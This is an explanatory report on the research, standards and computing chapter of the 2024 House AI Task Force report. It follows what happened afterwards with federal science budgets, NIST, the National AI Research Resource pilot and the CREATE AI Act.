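# The House AI Task Force report on federal research, the National AI Research Resource and NIST

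## What is the report, and what does its research chapter ask of Congress?

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives, twelve from each party, who spent most of 2024 studying what Congress should do about AI. On 17 December 2024 they published a 273-page report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, in 15 chapters on subjects ranging from data privacy to farming. One chapter, "Research, Development, and Standards", covers the federal government's role in funding AI research, in computers and data that researchers can share, and in the tests and technical standards that people use to judge AI systems. It contains 7 of the findings and 12 of the recommendations, which were not binding on Congress.

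### The Task Force and how it worked

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the Task Force in February 2024 and appointed twelve members each. They wanted it to explore how the country could stay ahead in AI while considering "guardrails that may be appropriate" (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had a master's degree in AI and had run a video game company, chaired it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair.

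The task force's members came from 20 different committees, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). This range matters because nearly every House committee deals with AI in some way, and a bill can stall over which committee has jurisdiction. Over ten months the group held 25 hearings and roundtables, as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025), and it consulted more than a hundred experts from industry, civil society and government. Obernolte dropped the custom of running meetings by seniority and party.

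The members adopted the recommendations unanimously, according to NOTUS in *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. Some hoped the group would continue, perhaps as a select subcommittee. But its work ended when it delivered the report, as Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) noted in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*.

The co-chairs wrote in their introductory letter that the report makes 85 recommendations, but the body of the report has 89. Kudrin and colleagues repeated the figure of 85, as did the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, in *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024).

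### What legal force it has

The full House never voted on the report, and no agency has to act on it. At the launch, Obernolte told reporters that the report would be effective only if future Congresses carried out some of its recommendations, according to NOTUS.

A bill becomes law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber pass it again over a veto. Congress normally needs two bills to start a new programme and pay for it, one to authorize the programme and one to fund it. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes an authorization as a provision of law that defines what the government may do. It can create an agency or a programme, attach conditions, and set a ceiling on later spending, but by itself it provides no money. An appropriation is the separate provision that lets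 an agency commit funds and draw them from the Treasury, usually for a limited period.

The separation of authorization from appropriation rests on rules that the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850, and the Constitution does not require it. Congress can therefore fund programmes it has never authorized and leave authorized ones unfunded. Both possibilities matter for AI research, where some of the best-known programmes began without their own statute.

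Codifying such a programme means writing it into statute. If an office exists only because a cabinet secretary created it, the next secretary can rename, redirect or close it. Codification removes much of that freedom but does not guarantee a budget.

### The agencies and programmes in the chapter

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research at universities, including AI research and education. It also runs the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, described below.

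The Department of Energy is also a large science agency. Its Office of Science funds AI research, and the department oversees the National Laboratories, where it operates the supercomputers Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, describes them as three of the world's fastest.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement agency and does not regulate anyone. Its best-known work on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to help organizations manage the risks of the AI systems they build or use.

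The AI Safety Institute was an office inside NIST for testing advanced AI models. The Biden administration established it in 2023 by executive decision, so it had no statute of its own when the report came out. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a planned national supply of computing for researchers and students who cannot buy their own. Congress defined it in the U.S. Code as a system offering computing power, AI-ready data sets, educational tools and user support. The NAIRR Task Force (2023), which is separate from the House AI Task Force, drew up the plan. It argued that unequal access to such resources narrowed the range of people and ideas in the field. NSF started a pilot in January 2024,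 and a bill, the CREATE AI Act, would make the NAIRR permanent.

### The law the chapter builds on

Most of these topics trace back to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Congress passed it as part of the annual $740 billion defence authorization bill, which President Trump vetoed. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 on 28 December 2020, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on 1 January 2021 (Inside Global Tech, *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI*, 2021).

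The text now forms a chapter of the U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). In it Congress ordered the president to run a national initiative to keep the United States in the lead in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare the workforce, and coordinate the research of civilian, military and intelligence agencies. An office under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy handles day-to-day support. An interagency committee has to write a strategic plan, revise it at least every three years, and propose a coordinated AI budget each year. An outside advisory committee reports on how the initiative is going, and its assigned topics include "progress toward artificial general intelligence". Congress also provided for a network of AI research institutes and told NSF to set up the group that designed the NAIRR.

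Much of the Task Force's chapter overlaps with this law. In 2020 Congress had already called for "sustained and consistent support" for AI research, for shared computing facilities and data sets, and for cooperation with allies. It had not created a permanent NAIRR (it ordered only a study and a plan) or an institute for testing advanced models.

Under the law, the initiative also expires on 1 January 2031. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee held a hearing in January 2026 partly to prepare for renewing it.

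### The findings and the recommendations

The report's findings describe the current situation and do not recommend action. The research chapter bases its case for public money on the finding that federal investment in fundamental research, meaning research with no product in view, made the current AI boom possible. The Task Force also found that a closed research ecosystem could limit American competitiveness, and that a wide gap often separates basic research in universities from commercial work in industry. Kudrin and colleagues highlighted a tension that the Task Force's members acknowledged, which is that private companies lead American AI research and development while the federal government remains a leading funder of AI research.

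The recommendations follow from there. Grouped by subject, the main ones are these:

| Subject | What the Task Force recommended |
|---|---|
| Research money | Continued support for the science agencies and their fundamental research; more transfer of university research to the market; public-private partnerships; support for research by small businesses |
| Shared resources | Easier access to the science agencies' computers and data; a look at how the NAIRR could help; use of AI to speed up discovery across the sciences |
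| Evaluation and standards | Research on how to test AI systems, and standardization of the tests; defence of the American approach to setting standards |
| Other | Monitoring of AI advances; a national AI strategy in line with wider technology strategy; international collaboration |

Evaluation here means testing what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it and what harm it could cause. Under the "American approach" to standards, industry and other interested parties agree on technical specifications among themselves, and these are voluntary unless a law or a contract adopts them. The Task Force described this approach, in the passage that ANSI quoted, as a process in which "technical merit wins the day".

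### How firmly the Task Force asked

The Task Force's recommendations differ in how strongly they are worded. It wrote that Congress "should continue to support" the science agencies in their research, "should consider supporting" better evaluations for testing, and "should examine" how the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) could help.

To follow all three recommendations, a later Congress would have to keep supporting the science agencies, but the wording doesn't specify an amount, so a flat budget could arguably qualify. It would also have to consider supporting evaluations, though it could then decide against it. A couple of hearings on the NAIRR would count as examining it, even if they produced no bill.

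In these three cases, the report uses its firmest verb for agencies that already have their laws and budgets, and softer verbs where the obvious next step would be new legislation, to make the NAIRR permanent or to give the AI Safety Institute a statute.

Some summaries make the report's recommendations sound firmer than they are. Kudrin and colleagues wrote that Congress "must" keep supporting AI research and "must" support AI evaluation, though the Task Force had asked Congress only to consider supporting evaluation. Headings can have the same effect. DLA Piper's list gives the recommendation on standards as an instruction to uphold the American approach. In the wording ANSI quoted, the federal government "can work with allies" to uphold it, which is closer to a suggestion.

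The choice of verbs matters more than usual here because 24 people from both parties had to approve the report without a dissenting vote, so each verb marks roughly how far the most reluctant member would go. The report left out specific bills because members disagreed over language and the effort became counterproductive, according to Axios in *What's next for the House AI report* (2024). It did not endorse even the CREATE AI Act, which Obernolte himself supported.

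Still, the verbs are weak evidence of what individual members wanted. A member who wrote "consider" may have opposed the idea, or may have favoured it and left the drafting to the committee in charge. Members could easily agree on "continue to support" because they were not setting a budget.

### Two principles behind the wording

The Task Force adopted seven general principles, which the report presents before its chapters. The engineering society ASME lists them in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report*. Two of the principles explain much of the research chapter.

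One is sectoral regulation, the idea that the agencies that already oversee medicine, cars or aircraft should also oversee AI in those fields, with no new AI regulator above them. "In America, we believe in regulating outcomes, not tools," Obernolte said at the launch, as DLA Piper reported. He also rejected universal licensing, but conceded that the existing agencies might need more resources, more technical talent and better evaluation standards. Medical and road-safety regulators both need to know whether a test of an AI system is valid, and NIST, as a measurement agency, can work that out once for both without regulating anyone. The chapter's interest in tests and voluntary standards therefore follows from the Task Force's view of regulation. This arrangement suits general-purpose models less well, because they belong to no particular sector.

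The other principle is incrementalism. The Task Force advised Congress to take small, targeted steps that it could revise as evidence came in, rather than build one grand framework. Verbs like "examine" and "consider" suit that method, but they also postpone decisions. Obernolte was comfortable with the delay, and told Axios of the unresolved disagreements, "We think we've got some runway." Lieu sounded less sure how much anyone could foresee. In the statement from Hakeem Jeffries's office, he cited the rapid change in AI software and hardware, said that "we don't know what we don't know" and called the report only a first step.

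### Four smaller recommendations

The recommendation to keep monitoring AI advances follows from the report's incremental approach, because if Congress is going to act in steps, someone has to track what changes between them. The 2020 law already provided for some of this monitoring by requiring its advisory committee to report to the president and Congress at least once every three years, though that is a slow cycle for AI.

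The Task Force favoured support for small businesses' AI research and development. In a separate chapter, it pointed to the NAIRR pilot as a source of data and computing that small firms struggle to get.

The report recommends aligning national plans for AI with the country's broader technology strategy. The interagency committee's strategic plan is the natural place to do this, and the U.S. Code already requires the committee to set goals, priorities and metrics there.

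International collaboration overlaps with the recommendation on standards, because much of the practical work with allies happens in the international bodies where standards are negotiated. The Task Force warned that federal policies on standards, trade or strategic competitors could put national interests at risk if they depart from the open, rules-based approach.

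## What did it recommend on research funding, and did the money follow?

The Task Force wanted Congress to keep supporting science agencies including NSF, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Congress has since kept most of the money in place, although the president has twice asked it to cut NSF's budget by more than half. It is harder to establish how much of that money reaches AI research.

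### The case for public money

The Task Force began by crediting American leadership in AI largely to "continued and consistent federal investments" over decades. The Association of American Universities (AAU) highlighted this passage in *House AI Task Force Report Underscores Importance of University Research*. The Task Force's example was NSF's support for neural networks, the software loosely modelled on brain cells that underlies today's AI systems. NSF was funding basic research on them fifty years ago, according to AAU (2026).

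Economists have long argued that companies spend less on fundamental research than would benefit the country as a whole. A company that pays for a general discovery captures only part of its value, because competitors can use it too. The Task Force listed national security, public health and weather prediction among the needs that industry has too little incentive to serve.

A few companies now do much of the leading work in AI, and they publish less of it, which leaves outsiders with fewer results to check or build on. The Task Force concluded that Congress should sustain federal grants, including those for measurement science, which in AI is the study of how to reliably measure properties such as accuracy or security.

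People in technology policy call the gap between a laboratory result and a product the "valley of death", because the research grant has run out and the idea is still too risky for private investors. To help university discoveries cross that gap, the Task Force wanted more technology transfer, meaning the licensing of university inventions and the founding of companies around them, and more partnerships in which agencies and companies share the cost. It also described the network of 27 National AI Research Institutes, which is backed by $500 million, an average of about $18.5 million each. It favoured using AI to speed up discovery in other sciences.

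### What the government was spending

The Task Force put federal spending on AI research at $2.9 billion in 2023, though the House Science Committee gave the same sum for 2022 in an earlier hearing paper. Non-defence spending rose from $560 million in fiscal 2018 to $2.1 billion in 2023. (A federal fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, and the budget years below are all fiscal years.)

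Those last two numbers suggest fast growth, almost a fourfold rise in five years. But the chapter's table of agencies shows that growth had stalled by the end of the period. The eight agencies in it spent about $2,412 million on AI research in 2022, had about $2,394 million in 2023 and requested about $2,457 million for 2024. That is a fall of under 1% and then a requested rise of under 3%, while prices rose faster. (The table's total for 2023 is higher than $2.1 billion, so the two tallies evidently count different things.)

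NSF's AI funding fell from $720 million in 2022 to $637.6 million in 2023. The administration requested $757.6 million for 2024, but NSF later gave its figure for that year as $635.65 million.

Private investment in American AI was $47.4 billion in 2022, about sixteen times the federal total for AI research. The comparison is rough because the private figure covers many kinds of investment.

The Task Force never said how much the federal government should contribute. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents academic and industrial computer scientists, pointed this out on the day of publication. CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) noted that a Senate working group had recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI, about fifteen times what the government was spending. CRA thought the Task Force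 was sending "the right signals" and wanted legislation to follow. The Association of American Universities was more positive, and stressed the passages on shared computing, commercialization and training. Both associations represent institutions that receive federal grants, so their approval was predictable.

### Does past success justify more money?

The neural-network example shows that public grants once produced very large benefits, but it doesn't show how often they do. The Task Force chose the example after the research had succeeded, and a fair test would also count the grants that produced nothing useful. Private laboratories have made fundamental advances too. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

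Economists have better evidence from comparing research areas or periods that received more public money with those that received less. NIH's rigid rules for ranking grant applications gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues, 2019) used these differences to show that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 additional patents by private companies.

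In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined the major changes in research appropriations for five federal agencies since the Second World War and tracked business productivity across the economy afterwards. They found that increases in non-defence research funding raised productivity in the long run, with an implied return of 150 to 300 percent.

These results are strong, but they either average over many fields or come from medicine. They cover decades when the government funded a larger share of American research than it does now. Neither study can show what an extra dollar achieves in a field where companies already spend many times more than the government.

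In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Austan Goolsbee (1998) argued that part of any new public research money goes to raising researchers' pay, because most research spending goes on salaries and the supply of trained researchers grows slowly. He estimated that the usual calculations overstate the benefits of research spending by 30 to 50 percent as a result. Higher pay also makes private research more expensive, so public projects can displace private ones. This objection is more pressing for AI than for most fields because companies already compete for a small pool of AI researchers.

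This objection is weaker against grants that train people, because graduate students add to the pool of researchers. The Task Force itself described university research as "teaching and training the next generation of researchers". Its argument therefore best supports spending public money on open AI results, methods of measurement and trained people, which companies have less reason to supply. The argument gives little help in deciding how much to spend, and the lack of a spending target reflects that as well as the members' caution.

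### Two rounds of budgets

President Trump's 2026 budget request included $3.9 billion for NSF, a cut of $4.9 billion, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, which AAU called a 3% cut from the year before. NSF had $9.06 billion in 2024, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request* page, and Congress broadly repeated that level for 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, Trump then cancelled $234 million of the 2025 money, meant for building research facilities, because he disagreed with Congress's decision to label it emergency spending. Compared with the 2025 money that remained, the 2026 cut was about 1%.

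All these sums are far below what Congress once planned. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, including $17.8 billion for 2026, but Congress appropriated about half of the 2026 amount.

The wider pattern for 2026 was similar. Congress gave all five agencies covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than Trump had requested. For defence, one of the five, it largely followed his request, which shifted research money from civilian agencies towards the military.

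For 2027, Trump again asked for deep cuts. The NIST figures below come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), and the NIH figures come from the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026).

| Agency total, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 8.8 | 8.75 | 3.96 |
| NIST | 1.16 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
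| NIH | 46.8 | 48.7 | 41.2 |

NIST's jump in 2026 is misleading because the total includes $663 million for one-time projects that members of Congress had specified, much of it for construction. Without that money, NIST had about $1.18 billion, 2% more than in 2025. The request for 2027 would cut that amount by 28%, though the cut looks like 54% when measured against the full 2026 total.

Congress has not settled the 2027 budgets. House appropriators backed $7 billion for NSF, a 20% cut. The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee did not publish its drafts until 12 November 2026, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. The committee proposed about $8.83 billion for NSF, and its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST. In early December the agencies were running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that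 expires on 11 December.

### AI's share of the money

AI has fared much better than the agencies that fund it, at least in the president's budget requests. For 2026, the administration wanted to halve NSF's budget but raise its AI funding 3.1% from the 2024 level, from $635.65 million to $655.23 million, according to NSF. AI's share of the agency's budget would have risen from 7% to about 17%. Congress provided $56 million for NIST's AI work in 2026, and Trump requested $73 million for 2027, mostly to expand the agency's AI testing office, while proposing to cut NIST's total budget. A White House (2025) memo had already put AI among the leading research priorities for 2027.

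The Task Force recommended continued support for the agencies' fundamental research, which is broader than a protected AI line. The difference matters because psychologists such as David Rumelhart did some of the key early work on neural networks, and their work could easily have fallen outside a budget line labelled "AI". In the 2027 request, NSF proposed to close its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, though it would move some grants in behavioural and cognitive science elsewhere. The Senate's draft rejects the closure.

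Money has also moved within NSF. Its main research account was $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*. But the directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, which helps turn research into products, grew by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates, including computer science, lost $860 million, or 16%. Congress had instructed NSF not to let any directorate fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six fell by more than that.

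The newer directorate's gain accounts for only about a third of that loss, and much of the rest went to other parts of the agency, such as polar programmes. Still, the Task Force had asked for both fundamental research and more technology transfer, and with a flat account, NSF funded growth in technology transfer partly with money taken from fundamental research. Small businesses, which the Task Force also wanted to help, received 41% of the technology directorate's 2025 budget because the law reserves that share for them.

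NSF has continued to fund the AI Institutes. In 2025 it announced $100 million for five new and continuing institutes and their coordinating hub, about as much per institute as before. For 2027 it expects to spend almost $200 million on all its research centres, which include the AI Institutes and centres for quantum and materials science.

NSF has also expanded its partnerships with industry. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, NSF is putting $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chip company NVIDIA, into open AI models for science that the Allen Institute for AI will build. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) also proposed "Tech Labs", independent full-time teams that would receive money as they reach milestones, to address the "valley of death" between research and commercial use.

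### The Genesis Mission

The recommendation to use AI for scientific discovery has had the most visible follow-up. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Energy Department and meant to combine federal scientific data and supercomputers so that AI systems can help carry out research. NSF plans to contribute automated experiments and very large data sets prepared for AI. It had separately offered up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can run remotely with AI.

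The money for AI in science seems to come largely from elsewhere in the science budget. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, while the government would spend $5 billion to promote AI in science. Agencies including NSF and NASA would supply that money, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

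The Energy Department's budget request follows the same pattern. Trump asked for $7.3 billion for its Office of Science in 2027, a 13% cut, according to a Duke University newsletter, *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. Of that, $1.2 billion would go to seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, leaving about $6.1 billion for the office's other work.

### From appropriations to grants

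Researchers receive appropriated money only when an agency awards it. Axios reported that in spring 2025 NSF halted grants that conflicted with Trump's executive orders, and its director resigned. The agency made 8,377 awards in 2025, down 21%, according to AIMBE (2026), a society of medical and biological engineers, even though its budget had barely changed. Fewer research teams received a new grant, but the money may still have been spent, since an agency can make larger awards or pay for several years at once.

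Members of Congress are increasingly worried about agencies that delay spending their funds or fail to spend them, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. The Senate's drafts would require more reporting on spending plans and the timely release of funding opportunities.

The White House budget office has also proposed new rules for federal grants. Critics said the rules would hand control of science funding to political appointees, and the House passed a stopgap bill that paused the changes (Kovac, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*). The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reports that the pause depends on the continuing resolution. The Senate's drafts would not block the rules, but they would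 keep the overhead rates that universities negotiated in 2024.

NSF may face all this without a permanent head. Its acting director leaves at the end of 2026, and the chair of the Senate health committee cancelled the vote on Trump's nominee, Jim O'Neill, in November.

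## Did it endorse the CREATE AI Act, and where does the research resource stand?

The Task Force described but did not endorse the CREATE AI Act, which would write the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) into law. The bill has since cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but the full House had not taken it up by September 2026. NSF has nonetheless funded a permanent centre to run the NAIRR. Neither the centre's budget nor the bill as introduced sets aside money for computers.

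### What the Task Force endorsed

The research chapter describes H.R. 5077, the version of the CREATE AI Act then before the House. Axios (2024) highlighted this on the day the report appeared, along with a line that the pilot "should be monitored in preparation for a possible full-scale NAIRR". The report recommends that Congress "examine" how the NAIRR could help.

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who sat on the Task Force and co-leads the CREATE AI Act, read the report more generously. He said in a statement published by the Augusta Free Press that the report "recommends codifying" the NAIRR and that the bill would do so.

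The research chapter doesn't go that far. Its call to monitor the pilot suggests that the Task Force had not decided whether to keep it, and the word "possible" leaves the decision open. Beyer may have been thinking of the education and workforce chapter, which recommends providing AI resources to build Americans' skills. The NAIRR is an obvious way to provide them. But even if that recommendation supports a permanent NAIRR, it doesn't endorse this particular bill, because the Task Force chose not to back specific legislation.

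### The shortage of computing

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), running for weeks or months. Few universities can afford that, so researchers who want to work on the largest models often have to join a company that owns the chips, and their universities lose their teaching as well as their research.

In 2020 Congress ordered a plan to address this, which the NAIRR Task Force published in 2023 as *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*. The task force's twelve members came in equal numbers from universities, government and private organizations. They expected wider access to help most in work such as auditing, testing and AI safety, as well as in sciences that use AI as a tool.

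### How the NAIRR would work

The NAIRR would be a network of computers that researchers would reach through one website. Universities, federal laboratories and cloud companies would supply the computers, and federal agencies would pay for them. The NAIRR Task Force wanted at least 18 suppliers once the system was fully running, with no single award above $200 million. It also hoped to have one machine at the start that could train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Data would sit in an open zone and a secure zone for legally protected material.

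Three bodies would share control. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy, because a single agency would probably favour research close to its own mission. An office inside NSF would oversee the budget and contracts. A non-governmental operator would run the website, train users and hand out computing time.

Jay Obernolte and Beyer kept this outline when they introduced H.R. 2385, the *CREATE AI Act of 2025*. Under their bill, the White House science adviser chairs the steering body and chooses its members. An undated alternative text on the House Science Committee Democrats' website would have had NSF's director co-chair the body with a representative of another agency in rotation. H.R. 2385 requires only three full-time staff in the NSF office, compared with the eight to ten proposed in the 2023 plan.

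Under the bill, researchers, teachers and students based in the United States could apply if they belonged to an American university, non-profit institution, federal agency or federally funded research centre. Those at small businesses that had received federal funding could also apply. NSF and the White House could admit other kinds of organization later.

The 2023 plan offered two ways to get computing time. An agency could attach NAIRR credits to its own grants, so a biologist with an NIH award would receive both money and computing time. Other applicants would apply to the operator. For a small request, worth about $1,000 and enough for one class for a semester, they would fill in a simple form and get an answer within two weeks. Expert panels would review larger requests every quarter, applying stricter standards as the size of the request increased. The operator's leaders would keep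 5 to 10 percent of the resources to allocate at their discretion for emergencies such as a pandemic.

H.R. 2385 would favor some subjects in these choices. The operator would have to give a "significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects mainly about topics such as privacy, ethics, safety or security, and put them first when demand exceeded supply. This may not be a strong preference for AI safety research, because the same clause admits any other topic that shows a project to be in the public interest, and most academic researchers could make that case.

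### What it would cost

The NAIRR Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would go to the suppliers of computing, data and training, $370 million to the operator and $30 million to outside evaluators. AI hardware ages quickly, so agencies would start a new $750 million round of purchases every two years and use what they bought in each round for six years.

The NAIRR Task Force based the estimate on one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. After allowing for unmet demand, it calculated that the agency's roughly 19,000 users had needed about $53 million per thousand users over those six years. At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve roughly 42,000 users. Yet the plan was to give 150,000 researchers 1,000 hours each per year at full capacity, so the task force must have assumed much cheaper computing or much lighter use.

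### Many small projects or a few large ones

The House Task Force's report notes that any shared resource of this kind involves a trade-off between using the same computers for many modest projects or for a few very large ones.

Under the 2023 plan, the first stage of the NAIRR would have supplied about 50 million hours a year on machines with four GPUs each. That could give 50,000 researchers 1,000 hours each. Alternatively, it could give 25,000 researchers 1,000 hours each and leave 25 million hours for 40 teams working at the scale of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Each team would use 625,000 hours, so supporting one would mean serving 625 fewer ordinary users.

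The plan's budget puts a rough price on this. At full capacity, suppliers would receive $375 million a year for about 150 million hours, or $2.50 an hour. An ordinary user would cost $2,500 a year and a GPT-3-scale team about $1.6 million. (The true price of an hour would be a little lower, since the $375 million also covers data and training materials.)

GPT-3 was already old when the plan came out. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than sixty times as much computation to train, by common outside estimates. The NAIRR's entire first-stage supply was enough to train GPT-3 80 times, so on the same chips it could have trained GPT-4 once, with little left over.

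The planned NAIRR was too small to let universities compete with the leading companies at building models. The choice was between broad access and a few dozen medium-sized training runs. Broad access suits people who test existing models or apply them to chemistry or medicine. The medium-sized runs matter more to researchers who study training itself, for example how an unwanted behaviour first appears in a model, because they need to control the process from the beginning. H.R. 2385 lets the steering body and the operator decide how to divide the resource between these uses.

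### The pilot so far

The pilot's first private partners included NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF had $30 million for the pilot in fiscal 2024, about 7% of the first-year amount proposed in the 2023 plan.

The pilot made its first 35 awards in May 2024 and had supported over 100 projects by the time the House report came out that December. By about September 2025 it had reached more than 400 research teams, backed by 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. A year later NSF counted over 800 projects and thousands of "innovators and students". The number of projects roughly doubled in a year, while the number of private partners, which NSF now gives as "over 25", hardly changed. These counts don't show whether the supply of computing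 also grew or each project got less.

They also measure access rather than results. CPS-VO credits the pilot with breakthroughs in agriculture, drug discovery, cybersecurity and education, but some of the teams might have found computing elsewhere. Partly for this reason, the 2023 plan set aside $5 million a year for independent evaluators, who were to compare the results with what would have happened without the NAIRR. H.R. 2385 also calls for an outside evaluator.

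### The permanent operations centre

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In September 2025, NSF opened a competition for a successor through *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). Proposals were due on 4 February 2026.

The San Diego Supercomputer Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner, won the award to run the NAIRR Operations Center. NSF will pay them $35 million over five years, as Bruch (2026) announced in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* on 1 September. Bruch, who works for the San Diego centre, wrote that the pilot had by then connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The Operations Center will build a single NAIRR website, train and support users, coordinate the suppliers and take over suitable parts of the pilot.

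This is much of the operator's job in the 2023 plan, but the award averages $7 million a year, compared with the roughly $60 million the NAIRR Task Force thought an operator would need. The award covers only operations, management and coordination. According to Grantexec's summary of the competition's terms, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the winner can't spend it on research or on buying infrastructure.

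The computers therefore have to come from somewhere else, and some will be public. Dan Stanzione, director of the Texas centre that leads NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, expects the facility to supply computing that NAIRR users will need for large projects. NSF is also paying for data systems that connect to the NAIRR. One, led by the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin, will link scientific data collections with computing across the country, according to CHTC (2026), a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin.

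The new arrangement still depends on NSF's own decision, and the award expires after five years, although NSF and the press describe the arrangement as permanent or long-term.

### The bill's progress

Members of both chambers first introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023. A Senate committee approved its version, S. 2714, in July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved H.R. 5077 on 11 September, along with eight other AI bills (Axios, 2024). Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, less than three weeks after the Task Force published its report.

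Obernolte and Beyer introduced H.R. 2385 on 26 March 2025. A Senate bill, S. 4441, followed in April 2026, and the House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). LegiScan lists 26 Democrats and 9 Republicans as sponsors, although the bill's author is a Republican.

Before the vote, the committee adopted a complete replacement text from Obernolte and an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. Both passed by voice vote, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. The replacement renames the bill the CREATE AI Act of 2026. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the bill's endorsers, including the engineers' society IEEE-USA and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies.

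LegiScan showed no further action by early September. After the June vote, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said in a statement from her office that she hoped the House would take up the bills before the end of this Congress. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills expire and must be reintroduced to be considered again.

The NAIRR could also become law as part of a larger bill. The draft Great American AI Act would establish it and override state AI laws, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A fight over state powers could therefore delay a computing programme that few members oppose.

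### Does the bill carry money?

The version of the CREATE AI Act that Obernolte and Beyer introduced in 2025 specifies no funding amount. Its one-sentence funding section lets the NAIRR accept "donations of cash, services, and personal property from the private sector". Federal agencies on the steering body could contribute money or computing from their own budgets. The operator could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier.

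MeriTalk (2025) called the reliance on donations a new twist in the 2025 version and noted that it came while the Trump administration was cutting federal spending. Leaving out new spending probably made the bill easier for Republicans to support and may help explain the unanimous vote. It also let members vote for the NAIRR without settling who would pay for it.

### Donated computers and other objections

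A company that donates computing can choose what to offer and can later withdraw it. Researchers who learn on its systems may also become its customers, and those who study its models may hesitate to annoy it. The 2023 plan also suggested that companies might contribute tools or computing in return for access to the NAIRR.

NSF argues that the partnership has made possible research and teaching that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible. This is plausible for a pilot that began with $30 million. Donors can also offer new hardware sooner than the government could buy it. The objection is harder to answer for a permanent resource. H.R. 2385 requires a mix of cloud services and machines on researchers' own sites, plus an open-source software environment, which would reduce dependence on any one company. But the requirement is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the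 operator has no duty to offer the mix if Congress provides no money.

The planned $440 million a year in public funding is about 5% of NSF's 2026 budget, and if that budget stays flat, NSF would have to take the money from grants and other facilities. The 2023 plan tried to reduce this burden by having several agencies pay for the computers, each from its own appropriation. Shared machines are also cheaper than having every university buy its own and leave it idle for part of the year. The value of the spending depends on the research it produces, which is another reason to evaluate the pilot properly.

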